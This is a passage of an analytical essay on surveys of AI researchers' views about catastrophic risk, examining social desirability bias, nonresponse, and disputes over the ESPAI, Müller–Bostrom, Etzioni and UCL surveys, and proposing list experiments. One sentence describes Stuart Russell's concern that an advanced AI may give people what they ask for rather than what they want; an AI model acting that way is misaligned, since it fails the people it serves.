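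Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points. If the public statements had created social pressure to express worry, stated concern should have risen. Grace and colleagues also found that the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose only from 68% to 70%, and nearly all of its increase since 2016 came before either statement. This is some evidence against widespread exaggeration, but it isn't strong, because far more participants finished the questionnaire in 2023, and researchers' real concern may have fallen by more than social pressure raised their answers.

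### Does answering online make people more candid?

Someone who fills in an online questionnaire has no interviewer to impress, which should weaken the pressure in both directions. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau tested this in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008). They randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interview, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire, and asked them about creditable and embarrassing parts of their academic experience. They then checked the answers against university records, which also let them separate inaccurate answers from differences in who replied.

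Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau found that graduates who answered a survey on the web disclosed more sensitive information, and did so more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. Those who used an automated telephone system fell in between. The researchers also found that whether people considered a question sensitive depended partly on their true situation. Similarly, a question about extinction might seem awkward to an AI researcher who is worried about it and harmless to one who isn't.

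The graduates were reporting facts, but the way people take a survey can also affect the attitudes they state. According to a summary by ICMA, an association of local government managers, the Pew Research Center found that people who answered by telephone were 14 percentage points more likely than those who answered online to say that gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination. Some may have expressed concern to the interviewer because it seemed the decent thing to say, and a researcher might exaggerate the risk from AI for the same reason. *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001) cites earlier research suggesting that computerised questionnaires reduce or even eliminate the tendency to give socially desirable answers on highly sensitive topics.

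These findings are about removing the interviewer, not about anonymity. The ESPAI had no interviewer, but its team emailed each researcher a private link and promised to anonymise the results. Respondents therefore had to trust the team to keep their answers confidential. Severin Field went further in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, telling participants that the project collected no personal information. Comparing the two surveys can't show how much difference this made, because Field recruited different people and asked different questions.

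Even complete anonymity would not remove every reason to misreport. A researcher who wants governments to act can raise the published average by giving a high estimate, and one who fears regulation can lower it. Michael and colleagues saw a related problem in their own survey, where participants may have agreed with a statement because they associated it with their own camp. They suggest treating the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior".

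### Two results that seem to conflict

In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% of the participants who were asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% of those asked about AI safety research wanted society to give it a higher priority. The first result could be a sign that researchers privately dismiss the risk and only sound worried when asked for a probability, but the second could be a sign that they are more worried than their probabilities suggest.

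The question about misunderstandings referred to "people's concerns" without specifying which people or which concerns. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been thinking of the general public's misunderstandings of AI. A researcher can believe that most people get their fears from films and still fear a different kind of disaster. Social pressure may also have influenced the answers, if worried researchers want to distance themselves from alarmed outsiders. The figure was 59% in 2022, and the difference between the two years is about the size of the margin of error on the 2023 figure alone.

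The question about priorities is just as ambiguous. Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as work aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI systems. Their examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret and studying long-term existential risks, so someone who cared only about unreliable software could say that safety research should get more priority. Participants were also comparing the priority it should have with the priority it has now, so a person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could sincerely think that society spends too little on reducing it.

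Favouring more safety research is also an easy way for respondents to sound responsible, because it commits them to nothing. But participants did not endorse everything that sounded responsible. Grace and colleagues described to them a problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. 54% called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, but participants did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

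The two results don't conflict. If the participants who received each question were representative of the same group, at least 25% of that group must hold both views, since 55% and 70% add up to 125%. Neither result can show whether researchers hide or exaggerate their concern, because both come from the same confidential questionnaire. Testing this would require comparing what researchers say when others can identify them with what they say anonymously.

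### Guesses about colleagues' views

Social pressure depends on what people believe their colleagues think, and those beliefs may be wrong. Michael and colleagues measured them in the Natural Language Processing (NLP) Community Metasurvey, a survey of computational linguists. After giving their own views, the 327 participants guessed what share of the target population would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges, such as 20–40%. Michael and colleagues averaged the guesses using the midpoint of each range.

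| Statement | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| NLP research will have a positive impact on the world in future | 71% | 87% |
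| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |

Researchers' average guess about their colleagues' views on catastrophe was only one percentage point too high, which gives no sign that they misjudged the norm as a group. An average guess of 15% would have meant that worried researchers were less isolated than their colleagues supposed and that many had a mistaken reason to keep quiet, while a guess of 60% would have meant that sceptics wrongly thought they were outnumbered.

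Individual researchers often misjudged their colleagues' views. Across the whole survey, participants' guesses were off by about 20 percentage points on average, and the most confident participants made the largest errors. Some probably thought that hardly any of their colleagues feared a catastrophe, and others that most did. Social pressure could therefore have led some to understate their concern and others to overstate it.

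The average may also be misleading, because people who have no idea tend to guess near 50%. If a quarter of the participants chose the middle range for this reason, the others guessed about 33% on average, slightly below the true figure. Even participants who guessed correctly would have had a mild reason to hide their fear of a catastrophe, because they would have known it put them in the minority.

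A more serious limitation is that participants were predicting how their colleagues would answer, not what those colleagues privately believed. If a fifth of worried researchers hid their concern and everyone predicted the answers correctly, the average guess would still match the survey result exactly. The close match is evidence that researchers knew how their colleagues would answer, but not that the answers were sincere.

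Responses to the statement about dubious research give some reassurance that participants were candid. Two thirds agreed with an unflattering judgement of their own field, far more than they had expected. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to speak up in public. If so, participants expressed a view in the survey that people usually keep to themselves. Agreement about catastrophe did not similarly exceed participants' predictions, which counts slightly against a large amount of hidden concern. However, the tendency to guess near 50% could explain much of the gap between predicted and actual agreement on dubious research.

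The metasurvey took place in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the public statements of 2023, so researchers may now have a different impression of their colleagues. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked participants how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, and only 10% said "a lot". Asking the same question about extinction would help to show whether worried or unworried researchers think their views differ from those of the field.

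### A test that could separate the two directions

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing what AI researchers say about catastrophe in public and in private. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) came closest in *Why They're Worried*, for which they asked early signatories of the letter calling for a pause why they had signed. But the interviewees all approved how the paper represented them, so it contains only what they were willing to say publicly.

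A list experiment could give a better estimate of what researchers privately think. Surveyors would show one random group of researchers four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed papers for a conference this year", and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. A second random group would see the same four statements plus "I think there is at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad". Nobody could tell which statements a person had counted, unless they counted all or none. If the first group averaged 1.9 and the second 2.5, about 60% of researchers would hold the added view.

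A third group would answer the question about extinction directly. If only 50% of them gave a probability of at least 5%, researchers were hiding concern when asked directly, and if 70% did, they were exaggerating it. A longer list might change how people count, so the surveyors should add to the first group's list a fifth statement that is true of nobody.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) analyses the main drawback of indirect questions, which can reduce bias but give less precise estimates. If 2,700 researchers, about as many as in the 2023 ESPAI, were split into three equal groups and the counts had a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error on the difference between the direct and indirect results would be about 10 percentage points. The experiment could easily miss an exaggeration of 8 points, which would have been enough to raise the ESPAI's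 median to 5%. Halving the margin would take more than 10,000 participants.

*Hidden Topics* (2026) reports list experiments on sensitive beliefs about AI, but the subjects were language models. Precision is much less of a problem with models than with researchers, because a model can answer the same list thousands of times under identical conditions, while each researcher would answer only once.

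A simpler experiment would ask everyone the direct question but vary how private the answers are. Half the participants would answer through a personal link, as in the ESPAI, and the other half through a page that didn't connect their answers to their email address. With 2,700 participants, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 4 percentage points. More concern in the second group would mean that the personal link had led people to hide their concern, while less would mean that it had led them to exaggerate. The surveyors would have to assign the groups after people had started the questionnaire, because a promise of anonymity in the invitation could change who replied.

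In both experiments, an overall difference of zero could mean that some researchers hide their concern while others exaggerate it. The surveyors should therefore first ask participants how worried they think their colleagues are. If social pressure affects answers, more privacy should raise stated concern among those who think their colleagues dismiss the risk, and lower it among those who think their colleagues take it seriously.

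## How each side uses nonresponse to dismiss unwelcome surveys

Every survey of AI researchers has nonrespondents, so until someone runs experiments like these, anyone who dislikes a result can say that the wrong people answered. People on both sides of the debate about AI risk have made this objection to results they disliked, and have also repeated results that had the same weakness.

### Bostrom's experts and Etzioni's Fellows

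In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people could destroy humanity. He cited expert surveys on when such machines might arrive, including one he had run with Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes that survey, which they sent to four groups. One of its questions was almost the same as the ESPAI's later question about long-run outcomes and gave "existential catastrophe" as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

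| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

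The groups with higher response rates were more worried. AGI researchers, who work on machines with general abilities like those of humans, made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the respondents. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the overall mean from 18% to about 12%.

The AGI researchers may have replied for some reason other than worry. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so those people knew who was writing to them. But whatever led the AGI researchers to reply, the survey overstated the average concern of the people invited.

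The correction to 12% assumes that the people who replied in each group were typical of that group, which Müller and Bostrom had reason to doubt. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI research, told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They therefore picked 28 nonrespondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email to take part. Only three did, two of them from the group of most cited authors. Those two expected human-level machines sooner than their group's average, which did not support the idea that nonrespondents were more sceptical, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three people were too few to judge by. They also compared only the dates, not the answers about risk.

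Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people, so he organised his own poll, which AI Impacts describes in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

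Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Russell was one of the 80 Fellows and had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni called anything later than 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so had in effect counted Russell among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could as easily have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

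They were right about the question, because a person can expect superintelligence in forty years and still fear it. Bostrom himself thought the experts in his surveys gave too little weight to late dates. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) notes that the two surveys look similar if Etzioni's question is treated as asking when superintelligence would be 90% likely. He adds that the ambiguous question and broad answer categories make it hard to conclude much.

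Nonresponse was not a serious problem for Etzioni's measurement of when Fellows expected superintelligence. Half of all the Fellows could have expected it within 25 years only if those Fellows were about one-twelfth as likely to reply as the others. The poll is good evidence that most Fellows thought superintelligence was a long way off, but it provides no evidence about how dangerous they thought it would be.

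Dafoe and Russell were less careful with the survey they preferred. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity. They did not mention that only 29 had replied. More than half of 29 could be as few as 15 people, in which case the number of all 100 researchers who held this view could be anywhere from 15 to 86. The 15% also includes outcomes that are "on balance bad", which respondents considered more likely on average (13%) than catastrophe (8%).

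In a response published in November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said his article had offered unique data and that researchers should use data to assess the risk of AI. He did not explain how a question about dates could show whether people saw a threat.

Walsh pointed out that AGI researchers had been the keenest to reply to Müller and Bostrom's survey and tended to expect human-level machines earlier than the other respondents. In early 2017 he asked 200 authors from two general AI conferences a similar question about dates. Their median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2061, compared with 2040 among Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The AGI researchers' eagerness to reply explains perhaps half of this gap, since the medians for Müller and Bostrom's other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. Walsh reports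 how many authors completed his own survey but not how many he invited, so readers cannot check his sample for the same problem.

### "Half of AI researchers"

After the 2022 ESPAI, people who wanted more attention paid to AI risk began to repeat the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traces the claim through several well-known figures. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made it on his website, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar claim in Time magazine. The historian Yuval Noah Harari attributed it in the New York Times to more than 700 leading academics.

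The claim came from the version of the extinction question about loss of control. Of the 162 people who answered it, 81 gave a probability of at least 10% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They were half of the respondents to that question, not half of all AI researchers, and their probabilities covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Harari's figure of more than 700 was roughly the number of people who took any part in the survey.

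Sundin, who writes for the technology site Warp News, objected that the survey's organisers had contacted 4,271 researchers, so 162 answers meant a response rate of only 4%. Other critics, including the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, put it at around 3%. Most of the researchers never had the chance to answer the question, so both figures give the false impression that about 96% declined.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave each participant a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short. Some participants received an extinction question that mentioned loss of control, and another 149 people answered a general version that did not. Those 149 were not given the loss-of-control question, so they had not skipped it.

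Sundin's method would have given a low response rate even if all 4,271 researchers had taken part. The 162 people who answered this version were 22% of the 738 participants. If the same proportion of all 4,271 had received and answered it, there would have been about 940 answers, which his method would have counted as a 22% response rate.

Giving a question to a random subset of participants makes the result less precise but does not bias it. With 162 answers, the margin of error on the 50% figure is about 8 percentage points either way. Nonresponse bias depends on who agreed to take the survey and who stayed long enough to reach the question. Of the researchers invited, 17% took part, and only 73% of those finished. If the extinction questions came near the end, as they did in 2023, the response rate for them was about 13%.

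The response rate is still low enough to justify an objection. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the others, the true share would be 40% instead of 50%. At a ratio of 2, it would be one third. The organisers could not rule out such a difference, so people who repeated the claim about half of AI researchers were more confident in it than the organisers were. In a discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), Zach Stein-Perlman, who had helped to analyse the data, wrote that he didn't think the team had any data on selection bias and that he couldn't think of a good way to measure it.

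Sundin also accused them of picking the more alarming question. The median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about loss of control, an inconsistency that also appeared in 2023. The organisers had pointed it out when they published the results. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that it may have arisen because different people received the two versions and the median was close to the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%.

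However, the question about long-run outcomes drew more answers and produced a figure almost as high. Of its 559 respondents, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Anyone who cited that figure should also have mentioned that 25% put the chance at zero. The claim about half of AI researchers therefore did not depend on a fluke among 162 people. Its main fault was that it described respondents as if they were the whole field.

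Sundin noted that on the long-run question, 20% of respondents thought an extremely good outcome at least 50% likely, compared with 9% for an extremely bad one. He joked that a headline could just as well promise that AI would lead to paradise. He then said that nobody should draw such conclusions from a survey with so few respondents, but that it was one data point that people should not ignore. He was fairly even-handed, but he mistook the larger number of answers to this question for a higher response rate, when the main reason was that the organisers had asked everyone this question.

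### The UCL survey and the ESPAI

The survey that people now most often set against the ESPAI had a response rate of about 4%, a figure that has been mistakenly given for the ESPAI itself. For that survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at UCL collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of arXiv, an online archive, between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024, they sent an invitation and two reminders to 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and offered no payment.

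O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Fewer people finished it, and the team analysed fewer still, because it excluded anyone who had not ticked "yes" on a consent form. The table compares the two surveys at each stage, as a share of all the addresses each team had.

| Stage | UCL survey, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 99,516 | 20,066 |
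| Opened or started the questionnaire | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

AI Impacts contrasts the UCL survey's 4% response rate with its own 15%, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The 4% includes only the questionnaires that the UCL team analysed, while the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one ESPAI question and leaves out addresses that did not work. The completion rates were 5.3% for the UCL survey and 13.2% for the ESPAI, a ratio of about two and a half rather than nearly four. O'Donovan and colleagues also chose a flattering figure. They describe their 7.6% as in line with the 8% that Bao and colleagues achieved in another survey of AI scientists, but their published results come from 4.3% of the people they invited.

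The best-known of those results comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories and put 3.4% of them (about 126) under existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). In a public article about the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation called this "a clear corrective to the media hype" about existential risk. The article gives the number of participants but not the response rate.

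#### What each team objects to

AI Impacts also complains that the UCL team reported no efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, was not transparent about how it chose the survey population, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts made these criticisms in October 2025, after the team's first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), but before its fuller paper of March 2026. The team answered some of them in that paper by explaining how it built its list and sent reminders. The consent rule presumably accounts for many of the excluded surveys.

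The complaint about measuring bias is still valid. O'Donovan and colleagues describe their respondents, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations, but do not compare them with nonrespondents. They write only that readers "can assume some self-selection bias". The ESPAI team did compare the two groups, and its payments and vague invitation protected against bias better than anything O'Donovan and colleagues describe.

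But AI Impacts does not say which way the UCL result is wrong, or by how much. It defends its own 15% response rate partly by citing the size of its mailing list. The UCL team used a list five times as long and did not pay respondents, so by the same reasoning its response rate should be lower.

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object mainly to the ESPAI's framing. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

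This criticism is partly fair, because a researcher who has never thought about extinction can still answer 5%, and the published median then looks like a considered forecast. But a probability question can reveal disagreement as well as hide it, as the range of answers in 2022 shows. The ESPAI also asked about present harms, which gave respondents other ways to express concern.

AI Impacts' focus is a reason to look for bias in who answers its surveys, but the UCL team has a point of view too. O'Donovan and colleagues argue in their introduction that the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones. Researchers who share that opinion might have been keener to answer their survey, just as worried researchers might be keener to answer AI Impacts. In both cases, this bias is only a hypothesis until someone shows that the organisers' views affected who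 replied.

#### Why both results can be true

The same researcher could have contributed to both headlines. Someone might think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to spread misinformation. When AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction, that person answers 5% and counts as concerned. When the UCL team asks what worries them most, they write "misinformation". People often worry most about what is likely or close at hand, so someone with a 5% chance of dying in the next ten years may still worry more about paying the rent.

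In the 2023 ESPAI, more than half of respondents were concerned, yet false information came first among the eleven scenarios and a catastrophe caused by badly set goals came seventh. The same respondents produced both results, so a difference in who replied cannot explain the contrast.

If the two surveys had reached equivalent groups, and everyone who named existential risk as their greatest worry also gave it at least a 5% chance, then only about 6% of the researchers who gave it at least that chance would worry about it most.

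The UCL team's categories also make the gap look wider. The ESPAI's extinction questions also covered disempowerment, but O'Donovan and colleagues gave that its own category, which had 1.0% of answers. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control, had 4.0%, advanced AI had 2.0%, and unspecified fears about safety had 1.6%. Together with existential risk, these categories come to 12%. That is an upper limit, because the team could put an answer in up to three categories, and some answers were probably about more ordinary problems. The UCL Centre itself concedes that the 3% figure for existential risk is incomplete, since more people were worried about control or alignment.

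The two teams also asked about different futures. In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. A researcher who doubts that AGI will ever exist has little reason to name it as a worry. For its long-run question, however, the ESPAI team told participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist.

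The selection ratio shows how little of the gap nonresponse could explain. If the two questions had measured the same thing in the same population, and only differences in who replied separated 57.8% from 3.4%, the ESPAI's selection ratio would have to be about 39 times the UCL survey's. For example, concerned researchers would have had to be about six times as likely as others to answer AI Impacts, and about one-sixth as likely as others to answer UCL. Even with the broader figure of 12%, the ESPAI's ratio would have to be ten times the UCL survey's. Explaining the disagreement by saying that one survey attracted the wrong people therefore requires an effect much larger than any that researchers have measured among AI experts.

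### Applying the same test to both sides

To make a useful objection about nonresponse, a critic needs to explain why people's views would affect whether they replied, say whether this would raise or lower the result, and estimate how strong the effect would have to be to change the conclusion. The critic should then apply the same test to a survey whose result they like.

A response rate alone does none of this. A survey with a 4% response rate can support some conclusions much better than others. The table shows how much selection it would take to overturn five claims from the disputes above.

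| Claim | Result among respondents | What would overturn it | Selection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most AAAI Fellows thought superintelligence was over 25 years away or would never come (2016) | 92.5% | Half expected it sooner | Those who expected it sooner were 12 times less likely to reply |
| About half of researchers put the risk from loss of control at 10% or more (2022 ESPAI) | 50% | The true share is a third | Those at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply |
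| Most researchers give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance (2023 ESPAI) | 57.8% | The true share is below half | Concerned researchers were over 1.37 times as likely to reply |
| At least a quarter of researchers do (2023 ESPAI) | 57.8% | The true share is below a quarter | Concerned researchers were over 4 times as likely to reply |
| Fewer than one in ten researchers worry most about existential risk (UCL) | 3.4% | The true share is one in ten | Those who worry most about it were 3.2 times less likely to reply |

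Someone who prefers the UCL result might suspect that AI Impacts' reputation attracted worried researchers, which would make the ESPAI overstate concern. Correcting for a selection ratio of 1.5 would lower its share of concerned researchers from 58% to 48%, a large minority but no longer a majority. To be consistent, this person should allow for a similar effect in the UCL survey, where an unpaid invitation from a team interested in AI's social effects may have appealed most to researchers who share that interest. If other researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply as those who worry most about existential risk, the true share of the latter would be 5% instead of 3.4%.

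The same assumption overturns a claim from the ESPAI but not the one from the UCL survey, because 58% is close to half and 3.4% is far from one in ten. Treating the two claims differently is therefore consistent. It would be a double standard to reject every ESPAI figure because 85% of researchers did not answer, and then accept the UCL figure when about 96% of those invited are missing from the analysis.

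Someone who prefers the ESPAI has to be just as consistent. They can say that the UCL survey had a lower response rate and weaker protection against bias, but to reject its finding that few researchers put existential risk first, they need a reason to think that those researchers were less than a third as likely to reply as others. If, like Christiano, they find a threefold gap in response rates implausible when critics propose it for the ESPAI, they should find it implausible here too, unless they can point to a relevant difference between the surveys. A better response to the UCL result is that the two surveys measured different things.

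People can check whether they judge nonresponse consistently by imagining that a survey had found the opposite result. Suppose the 2023 ESPAI had used the same invitation and had the same 15% response rate, but reported a median risk of zero. Both those who now accept that response rate and those who now dismiss the survey because of it would have to decide whether they still held the same view.
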